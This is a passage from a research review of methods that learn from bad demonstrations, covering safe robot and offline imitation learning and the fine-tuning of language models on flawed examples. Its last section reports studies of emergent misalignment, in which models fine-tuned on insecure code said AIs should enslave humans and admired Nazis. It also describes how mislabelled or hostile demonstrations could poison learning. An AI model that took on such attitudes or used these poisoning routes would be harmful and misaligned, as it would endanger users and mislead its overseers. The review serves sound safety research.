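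Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, given only these recordings of an expert's successes, found the goal but treated the unsafe cells like any others. The resulting policy therefore had an 82.6% chance of entering the unsafe area, which made it much more dangerous than the expert.

Zhou and Li repaired the policy by finding the failures it was likely to cause. They assume that somebody has specified the unsafe area, a limit on the probability of entering it, and a model of how the world responds to actions. The algorithm starts with a policy that is safe but may be useless, such as staying in the first cell, and then works as follows:

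1. Learn a policy from the expert's recordings.
2. Calculate its probability of entering the unsafe area.
3. If this is above the limit, list likely routes into the unsafe area until their combined probability exceeds the limit. These routes form a counterexample.
4. Learn a new reward that favours the expert's behaviour and the safe policies found so far over the counterexamples. Each time a policy fails the check, give more weight to avoiding the counterexamples and less to imitating the expert.
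5. Save each policy that passes the check, and then try again to get closer to the expert.

For example, if the limit is 20% and three routes have probabilities of 9%, 7% and 5%, together they form a counterexample because their total is 21%. The learner treats these routes as failed demonstrations, although no demonstrator took them. The repaired policy had a 19.0% chance of entering the unsafe area with a 20% limit and a 4.2% chance with a 5% limit, both lower than the expert's.

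The algorithm always returns a policy that meets the limit, but in the worst case this is the policy it started with. The guarantee also depends on an accurate model, and in two further tasks Zhou and Li had to build the model from sampled data.

Stricter limits also reduced performance. In a task where a cart has to balance a pole for up to 200 steps, the policy from ordinary learning lasted an average of 165 steps, with a 49.1% risk of breaking the safety rule. When the risk was limited to 10%, the policy lasted 136 steps and had a risk of 7.2%. With a 5% limit, it lasted 83 steps and had a risk of 0.04%. The safest policy let the pole fall after about eight steps. In another task, a car had to climb a hill without speeding near the edges. With a 20% limit, it never reached the top in time.

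### Recent robots that train on failures

Robot studies from 2025 and 2026 also rely heavily on the robot's own failures, which usually happen while it attempts the right task. Many of these robots use large models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Developers can collect failures by running the model, so nobody has to stage them.

A failure can be the starting point for a human correction. In *RoboFailAtlas* (2026), after a robot missed a grasp, dropped an object or put it in the wrong place, a person completed the task from there. The paper compared these corrections with an equal amount of extra demonstrations from normal starting positions, and found that the corrections helped in two real tasks with blocks. But corrections teach a robot to recover from a mistake, so they don't help when the mistake is irreversible, such as entering lava.

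Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Forward*, combined corrections with a direct way of steering away from failures. Their model creates each movement by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. One part of the model learns from successes and another from failures, and at each step the method subtracts some of the failure part's output from that of the success part. The strength of the subtraction is proportional to

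1 − cos(angle between the two outputs).

The strength is 0 when both parts give the same direction, as when a good run and a bad run both begin by reaching for the object, and highest when they give opposite directions. The robot can therefore copy the shared beginning of a failed run and avoid only the part that differs.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method in simulation with unfamiliar objects and cluttered scenes. The table shows success rates over 75 runs per task.

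| Task | Successes only | With corrections | With corrections and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cylinder | 14.7% | 53.3% | 62.7% |
| Stacking cubes | 16.0% | 41.3% | 48.0% |
| Sorting fruit | 10.7% | 54.7% | 64.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the corrections, and the steering added 7 to 10 percentage points. On a real robot arm picking up a cube, however, the steering raised success from 50% to 92% in 50 trials. That comparison used the same trained model with the steering on and off, so the corrections can't explain the difference. The researchers measured task completion but not harm.

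Other work looks at which failures, or which parts of them, to use. In *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?*, Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata (2026) select failures that closely resemble a success, since the small differences may show what caused the failure. They found that this selection helped a simulated arm learn to lift a cube. *TW-CRL* (2025) infers a reward from the timing of events in successful and failed runs. A review, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), describes GLIDE, a system that turns failures into explicit limits on the commands a robot may carry out.

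The labels that let a robot train on both good and bad runs can also apply to single actions. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, train a network to predict how many steps remain until the task is complete, and use it to label each action as better or worse than expected. On some of the hardest tasks, this method more than doubled the amount of work the robot completed and roughly halved its failure rate. The training also included expert corrections, so the bad runs account for only part of the improvement.

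These labels measure progress, which can differ from safety. A robot that saves time by brushing past a person could receive a positive label unless somebody counts the contact as a failure. The threshold for a positive label can also be relative. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which used this method as a baseline in its work with 96 robots, labelled only the top 30% of moments as positive, so a negative label there doesn't necessarily indicate harm.

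Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, measured harm as collisions. They collected successes and crashes from a navigation policy steering towards its goal in a simulated room. They used both to train an estimate of how promising each situation and action is, so the estimate is low where crashes are likely. The robot's policy learns only from the successful runs, with more weight on actions that have high estimates.

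Across three simulated rooms, two of them new to the robot, this method had a collision rate of 10.9%. The same learning algorithm had a rate of 12.3% with successes alone and 14.8% when it trained the policy directly on both successes and crashes. Adding crashes to the policy's training data thus made the robot less safe. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so the exact ranking is uncertain. In the hardest new room, even the best method collided in about a quarter of its runs.

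Wang and colleagues then moved the policies to two real robots, one with wheels and one with four legs, in places that the training data didn't cover. With their method, the robots reached the goals without collisions, while with the other methods they crashed or got stuck. This is a stronger test of generalisation than new starting positions in the same world, although Wang and colleagues report only individual routes for the real robots, not collision rates.

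## Offline experiments: separating bad behaviour from mixed recordings

Most of the robots and simulated agents described so far practised after seeing the recordings, and many failed during practice. Practice isn't acceptable if a failure could injure someone. Developers may then have only a few recordings that people have marked as bad, such as data from crashed cars, and a much larger unlabelled collection that mixes careful and dangerous behaviour. Learning from a fixed set of recordings, without trial runs, is called offline learning.

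Without trial runs, the learner can't find out what would happen if it did something nobody recorded. The developers also can't tune a method by testing the policies it produces, because they want to avoid running a badly tuned policy. Jang and colleagues therefore designed their method, SafeDICE, to need no tuning. They compared it with two methods that need a hand-picked weight for the bad recordings, one of them DExperts, which comes from work on language models. Both were sensitive to this weight, and a poor choice sometimes produced a policy that failed completely.

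### Subtracting the bad share

SafeDICE treats the unlabelled recordings as a mixture of two occupancies over pairs of state and action. If a share α of the mixture is bad, then

d_U = (1 − α) d_P + α d_N,

where U stands for unlabelled, P for preferred (good) and N for non-preferred (bad). The learner can estimate d_U and d_N from its recordings. If it also knew α, it could recover the good occupancy by subtraction:

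d_P = (d_U − α d_N) / (1 − α).

Jang and colleagues estimate α as the smallest value of d_U / d_N over all pairs, which is the largest share the learner can subtract without making any occupancy negative. The idea is that bad demonstrators probably do something often that good ones almost never do. Nearly every instance of it in the unlabelled recordings then comes from a bad run, so its frequency shows how common bad runs are.

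On the map with three exits, suppose every labelled walk ends in the lava, while half of the unlabelled walks end there and half at the goal. The lava exit is half as common in the unlabelled walks as in the labelled ones, so the estimated bad share is one half, which is correct. The subtraction removes the lava exit completely and leaves the route from the start through the hall to the goal, including the part that good and bad walks share.

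A real task has far too many pairs to count, so SafeDICE works as follows:

1. Train a discriminator to distinguish the labelled bad recordings from the unlabelled ones. Its output c approaches d_N / (d_U + d_N), so 1/c − 1 estimates d_U / d_N.
2. Take the lowest value of 1/c − 1 in the unlabelled recordings as the bad share α.
3. Give each pair of state and action a reward of log[(d_U − α d_N) / ((1 − α) d_U)]. If α is one half, the reward is 0.69 for actions that occur only in good runs, and it falls without limit as an action becomes exclusive to bad runs.
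4. Use these rewards to find the occupancy closest to the estimated good one among those that some policy could produce.
5. Clone the unlabelled recordings, giving each action more weight the more common it is in that occupancy than in the recordings.

### When good and bad demonstrators overlap

The estimate of α is exact only if bad demonstrators do at least one thing that good ones never do. Take a single state with two actions. Good demonstrators choose them with probabilities (0.2, 0.8), bad ones with (1, 0), and each group supplies half of the unlabelled recordings. The mixture is then (0.6, 0.4). The first action is 0.6 times as common in the mixture as among the bad demonstrators, so the learner estimates a bad share of 0.6 instead of 0.5. Subtracting this share gives

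((0.6 − 0.6 × 1) / 0.4, (0.4 − 0.6 × 0) / 0.4) = (0, 1).

The learner never takes the first action, although good demonstrators take it one time in five. The error is 0.2 in total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event.

This exceeds the bound given by Jang and colleagues, who state that the error is at most ε / (1 + ε), where ε is the lowest ratio of good to bad occupancy. Here ε is 0.2, so their bound is 0.167. The discrepancy comes from a sign error in their appendix. One minus the estimated share should equal (1 − α)(1 − ε), but the proof has (1 − α)(1 + ε). With the sign corrected, the same argument gives a bound of ε, which the example reaches exactly. The error still approaches zero as ε does, so the mistake doesn't undermine the method.

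When the occupancies are known exactly, the estimated share of bad behaviour is never too low, so the learner may discard some good behaviour but keeps nothing that only bad demonstrators do. A trained discriminator is less reliable, because one extreme output among many thousands of recorded steps can make the estimate too low. If 80% of the unlabelled behaviour is bad but the estimate is 50%, bad behaviour still makes up 60% of what the learner imitates.

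Subtraction also fails to remove a hazard that is missing from the labels. Suppose a third of the unlabelled walks end at the goal, a third in the lava and a third in the pit, while all the labelled walks end in the lava. Removing the lava walks leaves equal numbers of goal and pit walks. Compared with cloning everything, the learner's total risk falls from two thirds to one half, but its risk of entering the pit rises from one third to one half.

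Jang and colleagues tested a milder mismatch in a small grid world, where the labelled and unlabelled recordings contained the same two kinds of bad behaviour in different proportions. They report that SafeDICE avoided both kinds completely. Exact subtraction would leave some of whichever kind the labels underrepresent, so this result may not extend to larger mismatches.

### How much harm the subtraction removed

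Jang and colleagues trained two demonstrators for each of five simulated tasks, one that took the cost into account and one that ignored it. The learner received 10 to 80 labelled bad runs and 2,000 to 5,000 unlabelled runs. The table compares SafeDICE with cloning all the unlabelled runs.

| Task | Cost, cloning everything | Cost, SafeDICE | Cost, careful demonstrator | Runs over the cost limit, cloning and SafeDICE |
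|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 184 | 155 | 72 | 48% and 34% |
| Walker | 152 | 69 | 56 | 22% and 0% |
| Quadruped | 178 | 148 | 97 | 38% and 24% |
| Goal | 51 | 39 | 14 | 38% and 21% |
| Button | 98 | 71 | 12 | 49% and 30% |

SafeDICE reduced harm in every task, but it came close to the careful demonstrator only in Walker. In Cartpole, some starting positions make a violation unavoidable. In the other tasks, the learner apparently kept imitating a lot of bad behaviour.

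The reduction came with little loss of return in four of the tasks. In Button, where a robot has to press a series of buttons without entering hazards or touching obstacles, the normalised return fell from 89 to 71. The careful demonstrator earned a much lower return there than the careless one (8.3 against 21.9), so a learner that imitates the careful one well should earn less too.

Jang and colleagues also ran an existing method, COptiDICE, which received the true reward and cost of every recorded step. SafeDICE had a lower cost than COptiDICE in Walker, Goal and Button, and a higher one in Cartpole and Quadruped. Labelling a few whole recordings was therefore sometimes as useful as annotating every step, at least with these two algorithms.

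### Avoidance with recorded actions only

*UNIQ* criticises SafeDICE for imitating what remains of the mixture, which may not be worth imitating if the unlabelled recordings are poor. UNIQ's algorithm jointly learns a reward that is low for the bad recordings and a policy that earns a lot of this reward. This is equivalent to maximising a distance between the occupancies of the learner and the bad demonstrator.

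On its own, this objective would make the pit as attractive as the goal, but UNIQ's last step prevents that. After estimating each action's value under the inferred reward, UNIQ clones the unlabelled recordings, giving more weight to actions with higher values. If one action's value is 2 lower than another's, it gets about a seventh of the weight, and an action that nobody recorded gets none. If the unlabelled walks lead only to the goal and the lava, the learner avoids the lava and isn't trained to enter the pit.

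UNIQ learns good behaviour entirely from the unlabelled recordings. Versions trained on the bad recordings alone gave inconsistent results and never learned a correct policy. The quality of the unlabelled data also affected the results, although the *UNIQ* paper argues that in theory it should not. In one task with 1,600 unsafe runs in the unlabelled collection, UNIQ's cost rose from 12.2 to 55.5 when the number of safe runs fell from 1,600 to 100.

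That task was Point-Button, in which a simple wheeled robot presses buttons. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, UNIQ had a cost of 12.2, compared with 66.5 for SafeDICE. UNIQ's return was also much lower, at 8.8 against 23.0.

### Doing less or taking more care

A robot that never moves has a cost of about 0, so a low cost doesn't prove that a learner has become careful. *UNIQ* also reports results for a policy cloned from the safe recordings alone, which is a useful comparison. On Point-Button, this policy had a return of 16.4 and a cost of 29.1. UNIQ had less than half that cost, but also only about half the return.

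Another comparison uses an imaginary robot that follows SafeDICE's policy in some episodes and stands still in the rest. If it earns nothing and does no harm while idle, its average return and cost are both proportional to the share of episodes in which it follows the policy. The last column below shows its cost when it follows the policy just often enough to match UNIQ's return. All rows are for equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs.

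| Task | SafeDICE return and cost | UNIQ return and cost | Cost of a part-time SafeDICE robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal | 26.6 and 36.3 | 20.7 and 23.5 | 28.2 |
| Car-Goal | 29.8 and 36.4 | 21.0 and 15.4 | 25.7 |
| Point-Button | 23.0 and 66.5 | 8.8 and 12.2 | 25.4 |
| Car-Button | 11.8 and 116.2 | 2.3 and 35.9 | 22.6 |

On Point-Button, working less would cut SafeDICE's cost from 66.5 to 25.4, about three quarters of the way to UNIQ's 12.2. The remaining quarter of the gap reflects UNIQ's greater care. On Car-Button, UNIQ did more harm than the part-time robot for the same return, so its lower cost there is not evidence of care. This was also true with fewer safe recordings. In the other three tasks, UNIQ did better than the part-time robot at every mixture tested.

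Learning by avoidance is hard on the button tasks because the unsafe demonstrators were also more productive. On Point-Button they earned 30.0 on average, against 15.6 for the safe demonstrators. Reaching a button quickly is therefore typical of bad recordings, so a learner that avoids whatever is typical of them loses some of the skill along with the harmful behaviour.

UNIQ avoided this loss in a task where a four-legged robot had to run under a speed limit, and where safe and unsafe demonstrators had similar returns. The unlabelled collection contained four unsafe runs for every safe one. With one labelled unsafe run, UNIQ reached a return of 2,841 and a cost of 16.9, while SafeDICE had a return of 2,724 and a cost of 506.5. But similar demonstrator returns don't guarantee such a result. On Point-Goal, the safe and unsafe demonstrators also had similar returns (25.3 and 26.8), yet with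 equal shares of safe and unsafe runs, UNIQ's return was only 20.7, against 25.9 for a policy cloned from the safe runs alone.

The navigation tasks set a cost limit of 25, or 50 for Car-Button. UNIQ's average cost was within the limit in 5 of the 12 combinations of task and mixture, and no other learner in the main comparison met it in any of them. If the limit is strict, a return of 8.8 with a cost within it is better than a return of 23.0 with a cost well above it. But some runs can have a much higher cost than the average. On Point-Goal with equal shares, the worst tenth of UNIQ's runs had an average cost of 101, slightly higher than SafeDICE's 95, though UNIQ's figure has a wide margin of error.

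### One expert recording and ten bad ones

An expert recording can show which parts of a bad run are worth keeping. ContraDICE, the algorithm that Hoang and colleagues built in 2025 on the difference between two KL divergences, uses good, bad and unlabelled recordings together. It gives each recorded action a weight of

[(G / U) × (U / B)^α]^(1/(1−α)),

where G, B and U say how common the action is in the good, bad and unlabelled recordings. Here α sets the influence of the bad recordings and is not their share of the mixture. The weight determines how strongly training raises the action's estimated value, and the policy then clones the recordings with a preference for high-valued actions.

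In most of the running tasks, α was 0.6. An action then has a weight of 81 if, compared with the unlabelled recordings, it is three times as common in the good recordings and a third as common in the bad ones. Its weight is 3 if it is three times as common in both, and 1 if it is equally common in all three. The learner can therefore keep the skills that a bad demonstrator shares with an expert.

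Hoang and colleagues tested 18 combinations of tasks and recordings, each with one expert run and 10 or 25 bad ones. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert roughly 100, ContraDICE averaged 94.1, compared with 78.8 for a version without the bad recordings. In one task, where a simulated hand moves an object, the bad recordings raised the score from 34.5 to 92.1. Hoang and colleagues estimate that two to five bad recordings helped about as much as one good one.

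These scores measure skill, and the tests included no safety cost. The bad runs in the locomotion tasks came from random or half-trained policies, which perform poorly but aren't especially dangerous. The results show that bad recordings can help a learner imitate an expert, but not that they make the learner safer.

The method also has settings that the researchers chose separately for each task. In one task with a hopping robot, changing one setting from 1 to 30 raised the score from 4.7 to 94.4. Developers who can't run trials would have no direct way to find out which value works.

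### Finding the harmful step

A label covers a whole recording even if the harm took only a second. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, try to work out which steps were risky. They use multiple instance learning, in which a learner knows something about a bag of items but not about any single item. Each bag here holds K recordings. A bag from the labelled collection contains only bad runs, while one from the unlabelled collection contains at least one good run with probability

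1 − (1 − p)^K,

where p is the share of good runs. If one run in ten is good, this is 10% for a bag of one, 57% for a bag of eight and 99.9% for a bag of 64.

Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw one bag from each collection.
2. Use a network to give every step in the recordings a cost between 0 and 1.
3. Add up the discounted costs in each recording, and average the totals over each bag.
4. Adjust the network so that the labelled bag gets a higher average than the unlabelled one.

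The comparison can show where on the map the harm occurs. Suppose again that half of the unlabelled walks end at the goal and half in the lava. Without discounting, the difference between the two averages is half of the lava's cost minus half of the goal's. The costs of the start and the hall cancel because every walk includes both. Training therefore raises the lava's cost and lowers the goal's, but the difference gives no signal to change the other two.

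However, the network will also assign a higher cost to anything that merely accompanies the harm. If drivers who run red lights change lanes more often than careful drivers, the cost of changing lanes will rise too.

Burnwal and colleagues prove that the labelled bag scores higher with the probability given above, assuming that all bad runs have a similar cost. This assumption matters when good runs are scarce. Suppose bad runs have an average cost of 100 with a standard deviation of 30. The average over a bag of 128 then varies by about 2.7 from one draw to the next, while replacing one bad run with a harmless one lowers it by only 0.8. The labelled bag will therefore often score lower, even though the unlabelled bag almost certainly contains a good run.

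SafeMIL then trains a policy to imitate the unlabelled recordings, giving less weight to those with a higher total estimated cost. An increase of 1 in this total cuts a recording's weight to about a seventh. The harmless parts of a bad recording therefore lose most of their influence along with the rest, even though the network estimates a separate cost for each step. Burnwal and colleagues also tried weighting single steps, which made little difference to cost or return on two tasks. They didn't check whether the steps with high estimated costs were the harmful ones, although their datasets originally came with the true costs.

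The SafeMIL experiments used 50 labelled and 200 unlabelled runs per task. The table shows the learner's average cost minus that of a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs. A negative number means the learner did less harm than the reference policy.

| Task | SafeMIL | SafeDICE | Best method other than SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker under a speed limit | 1.2 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
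| Swimmer under a speed limit | 10.2 | 142.6 | 60.4 |
| Ant under a speed limit | 0.9 | 41.0 | 25.7 |
| Point-Circle | 39.2 | 65.4 | 4.8 |
| Point-Goal | 5.6 | 11.1 | 10.3 |
| Point-Button | −10.3 | −11.1 | −15.4 |

SafeMIL had the lowest cost in four of the six tasks, with returns close to those of the other methods in the three speed-limited tasks. In Point-Circle, a simpler method that compares one recording at a time did much better. Burnwal and colleagues report a median improvement by a factor of 3.7 over the best baseline. This factor is hard to interpret because it is a ratio of differences from a reference policy. For instance, the factor of 30 for Ant is large mainly because SafeMIL's excess cost was close to 0.

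### Costs that look ahead

For SafeMIL, Burnwal and colleagues took the safe runs from the quarter of all runs with the lowest cost, and the unsafe runs from the quarter with the highest cost. Real recordings don't divide so neatly. In OSIL, they drop this division, and the unlabelled runs may have any cost as long as they achieve a high return.

OSIL also learns a cost for each step by comparing labelled recordings with unlabelled ones. Another part of its training gives nearby steps in a recording similar internal representations. This probably spreads the estimated cost to the steps before and after the harm, which could serve as an early warning but makes the harmful step harder to isolate.

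Some of the unlabelled runs in these comparisons are as bad as the labelled ones. Burnwal and colleagues found that this did not hurt performance, because unlabelled runs have a lower cost on average. It may hurt when good runs are rare. *UNIQ* reports that a method trained on similar comparisons failed because most of them compared one bad run with another. In the paper's hardest setting, about 94% of the unlabelled runs came from the unsafe demonstrator.

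OSIL uses the step costs to estimate a long-term cost for each action, which includes the discounted cost of everything that follows. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action that leads to a cost of 1 ten steps later has a long-term cost of about 0.90, so a turn towards the lava counts as almost as bad as the lava itself. The learner clones the unlabelled runs, while a penalty that adjusts during training keeps its expected long-term cost below a limit. In principle, the learner can copy the useful beginning of a bad run and stop copying before the harm.

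Cloning takes the place of a reward here, on the grounds that the unlabelled runs already earn a lot. Burnwal and colleagues prove that the learner's return is at least

J_U − (2ε / (1 − γ)) √D,

where J_U is the return of the policy behind the unlabelled runs, D is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state, γ is the discount factor and ε is the most that a single action can change the expected return. With γ at 0.99 and D at only 0.01, the bound still permits a loss of 20ε. It gives a reason to stay close to the recordings but hardly limits the loss in practice.

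A policy that meets the safety limit can still exceed a limit on real harm, because the safety limit applies to an estimated cost whose scale comes from comparisons between recordings. To evaluate its own choices, the learner also needs cost estimates for actions that may not appear in any recording, and its estimates are least reliable for those actions. The researchers summarise OSIL's policies as nearly 2.8 times better than those of the best competing method across speed-limited and navigation tasks.

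### What the recordings must contain

All of these methods treat behaviour as bad if it is more common in the labelled bad recordings than elsewhere, so a few wrong labels need not change the result. For example, if one in ten of the walks labelled bad actually ends at the goal, and half of the unlabelled walks do, SafeDICE would still recover a policy that always walks to the goal.

But wrong labels can also reverse the result. Suppose 10% of the unlabelled walks end at the goal, and 20% of the walks labelled bad do too, because of labelling mistakes. Walks to the goal are then half as common in the unlabelled collection as in the labelled one, so SafeDICE estimates that half of the unlabelled walks are bad. It subtracts half of the labelled occupancy, which removes every walk to the goal, and the learner always walks into the lava. This happens even though most of the labels were right,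 because the labelled collection contained proportionally more good behaviour than the unlabelled one. A hostile demonstrator could cause this by behaving well in recordings that it expects people to mark as bad.

The experiments with SafeDICE, UNIQ and SafeMIL used labels based on the simulator's costs or the demonstrator's identity, so they don't show how much harm human labellers' mistakes would cause.

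The unlabelled collection must also contain the good behaviour the learner is meant to learn. If all the recordings show walks into the lava, SafeDICE estimates a bad share of 1 and has nothing left to imitate. UNIQ has only the lava exit to clone. Bad recordings can help a learner choose between recorded behaviours, but they don't supply a safe alternative that nobody recorded.

All the methods except ContraDICE assume the bad demonstrator is good at its task but ignores the cost. Jang and colleagues built this into their data by training both demonstrators to do the task, and in four of the five tasks the two demonstrators' returns differed by less than 1%. UNIQ trained its unsafe demonstrator with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and no safety constraint. SafeMIL, like OSIL, counts only high-return runs as bad recordings.

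This is the indifferent demonstrator, like the driver who runs red lights. SafeDICE's subtraction doesn't depend on the demonstrator's aims, so it would remove the walks of one that seeks the lava just as well as those of one that ignores it. But the experiments don't show how well these methods work with harm-seeking demonstrators. A demonstrator that lapses once in a thousand runs would be even harder to handle, because SafeDICE's discriminator would have to estimate a share of bad runs as small as 0.1%.

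### New layouts but familiar hazards

The obstacle layout in the navigation tasks changes from one episode to the next, so the trained robots probably met arrangements that the recordings did not contain. This is a modest test of generalisation. In the experiments with SafeDICE, UNIQ, ContraDICE and SafeMIL, the researchers tested each policy on the same robot, task and kind of hazard it was trained on.

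A learned cost is more likely to transfer than a set of weights on recorded actions, because developers can apply it to new situations. Its ability to protect the learner from the unrecorded pit again depends on whether it responds to the warning sign or to the heat, and the comparisons that produce the cost don't determine which. A simple test would be to train the cost on recordings with one hazard and evaluate it on another.

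## Language model experiments: what models pick up from bad examples

Offline methods treat bad recordings differently from the rest, by subtracting them or by penalizing whatever is typical of them. Ordinary fine-tuning of a language model does neither. If a trainer adds a bad example with a note labelling it as bad, the model is trained to predict the note like any other text.

### Why a warning is only more text

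A language model trained on a text with words x₁, x₂ and so on minimises the loss

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gives to each word after the words before it. If the model gives a line of insecure code a probability of 0.1, the line adds 2.3 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.1, so training makes the line more probable. This happens whether the author recommended the line or condemned it, because every term in the sum has the same sign.

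A warning can still make a difference, because it becomes part of the context for the words that follow. Suppose the answers in the training data consist of a warning W and then bad code B. The probability that the model gives such an answer to a request r is

p(W, B | r) = p(W | r) × p(B | r, W).

Training raises both factors. If they start at 0.01 and 0.5, the model writes a warning followed by bad code in one answer out of 200. If both reach 0.9, it does so in 81% of answers. But these examples never show bad code without a warning, so they don't determine whether the model learns to write the code only after a warning or even without one.

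When trainers fine-tune a chatbot, they often compute the training loss only on the assistant's replies and use the user's messages as context. If a user's message contains a warning, the model learns to write the code when it sees that warning, but it doesn't learn to write the warning.

### Code marked "DO NOT USE"

In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested whether such warnings work. Enkhbayar fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with about 3 billion parameters, on clean code mixed with different kinds of text about security flaws. The model was then asked to write code for tasks where the same flaws could appear, such as database queries and logins.

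| Training | Answers with vulnerable code |
|---|---|
| Vulnerable code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Vulnerable code marked with warnings | 76.7% |
| Prose descriptions of flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Mentions of flaws in fiction or news | 23.3% |
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% |
| Extra-clean code | 10.0% |

Fine-tuning on code marked "DO NOT USE" made models produce vulnerable code more than four times as often as they did without fine-tuning. Enkhbayar concludes that models learn what text tends to follow a context, not why the text was put there, and that developers should assume negative examples will teach models the same way positive ones do.

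All six rates are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 answers per condition. The warning would then have reduced the number of vulnerable answers from 25 to 23. With so few answers, the data are compatible with the warning having any effect from a reduction of 27 percentage points to an increase of 13. The warned code still clearly did harm, since 23 vulnerable answers is far more than the 5 without fine-tuning. The smaller effects of prose descriptions and extra-clean code could be due to chance.

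Every answer from the model trained on warnings also repeated the warning format, as we would expect from the product of the two probabilities. This makes the result harder to interpret. If a programmer asks for a login page and gets vulnerable code labelled "DO NOT USE", the answer is useless but less dangerous than the same code without the label. Because every answer included the warning, the experiment can't show whether the model would also write the code without it.

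Enkhbayar looked for an explanation inside a different small model, Gemma-2-2B, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into often interpretable features. One feature associated with running code was about equally active when the model wrote vulnerable code with and without a warning, and much less active when it wrote secure code. Enkhbayar interprets this to mean that the model doesn't separate describing a flaw from committing it. But the code was vulnerable with or without the warning, so we would expect some overlap even in a model that understood the warning perfectly.

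Attempts to correct the problem gave mixed results. Instructions to write secure code had no effect, but telling the model that its training might be compromised reduced the rate of vulnerable code to 0%. Fine-tuning with several of the relevant features switched off also reduced it to 0%, but switching them off only while the model wrote its answers did not help. All of these results come from one author, who tested two small models in one domain. Larger models may make better use of a warning, and a warning about a chatbot's tone may work differently from one about code.

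### When a narrow bad habit spreads

Bad examples can also affect behaviour that has nothing to do with them. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about this work, Evans (2025) describes the user in the examples as a novice who asks for simple Python code and gets code with an unmentioned flaw. The researchers then asked the model open questions, such as what it thought about humans and AIs. In some answers, the model said that AIs should enslave humans, expressed admiration for Nazis or gave dangerous advice.

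In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad example leads to broadly harmful behaviour. Evans stresses that the model trained on insecure code was inconsistent and often gave normal answers. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers substantially more often. The insecure-code model also behaved differently from a model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. It still refused most such requests, so the training had not simply removed its safeguards.

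Other researchers have reproduced the effect many times:

- Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found it after training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, but not after training on correct advice. When someone asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank.
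- Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers. Between 17% and 35% of their answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good answers in the same fields.
- *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment scores after training on insecure code in four model families, including the much larger Qwen3.5.

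### Asking for insecure code in order to teach

One of the original controls kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. Evans reports basically no misalignment in the resulting model. Both models learned to write the same code, so the difference must come from what the requests implied about the assistant.

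Evans suggests that a well-meaning assistant is unlikely to write insecure code without disclosing it, while a malicious one is more likely to, so each step of training on such code makes the assistant slightly more malicious. The assistant could fit the data by becoming malicious only when it writes code, but the data contain no examples of good behaviour elsewhere to keep the change limited to coding.

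The Bayesian calculation for the walks into the lava helps explain this. Suppose a well-meaning assistant would hide a flaw in 1% of its answers and a malicious one in 50%. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 50. If the user has asked for a flaw, both assistants would almost always supply one, so the odds barely change. Fine-tuning does not literally compare two such assistants, and the flawed code could also come from an incompetent one.

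*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on the teaching examples still write insecure code at similar rates. The teaching context limits how far the behaviour spreads, but a developer who wanted a model to avoid insecure code would still have failed.

The limit is also incomplete. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the teaching experiment with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they wrapped those questions in a message about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, even though the message included a statement that the answer would not contain intentional errors. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with the same message, so the wording alone did not cause the misalignment. In GPT-4o, however, the rate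 was only 0.3%.

### How far the behaviour spreads

Harmful behaviour seems to spread most easily to situations that resemble the training examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

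Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar result. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers asked for answers as a Python string, the rate was 25%. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had found that about 200 good examples were enough to suppress misalignment after training on insecure code. After 10,000 good examples, Dubiński and colleagues still got misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when they used the Python format.

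In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's internal activity on each test question was from its average activity on the training examples, before fine-tuning. The further a question was from that average, the less harmful the answers became after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The same content caused 52.5% less misalignment on average when it appeared as code instead of advice.

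Li and colleagues use these results to dispute a popular explanation that the model takes on an evil character. A model told to play such a character shows no comparable decline with distance. Wang and colleagues, however, found an internal feature in GPT-4o that represents a toxic character. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. The two findings are compatible if training on bad examples strengthens such features more in some situations than in others, which would also explain the fishing trip.

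Measured rates of misalignment depend heavily on how researchers train and test the model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and that researchers can mistake a loss of ability for a change in behaviour. Comparing rates within one study, such as between models trained on insecure and secure code, is therefore more informative than comparing rates across studies.

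### Which examples cause the misalignment

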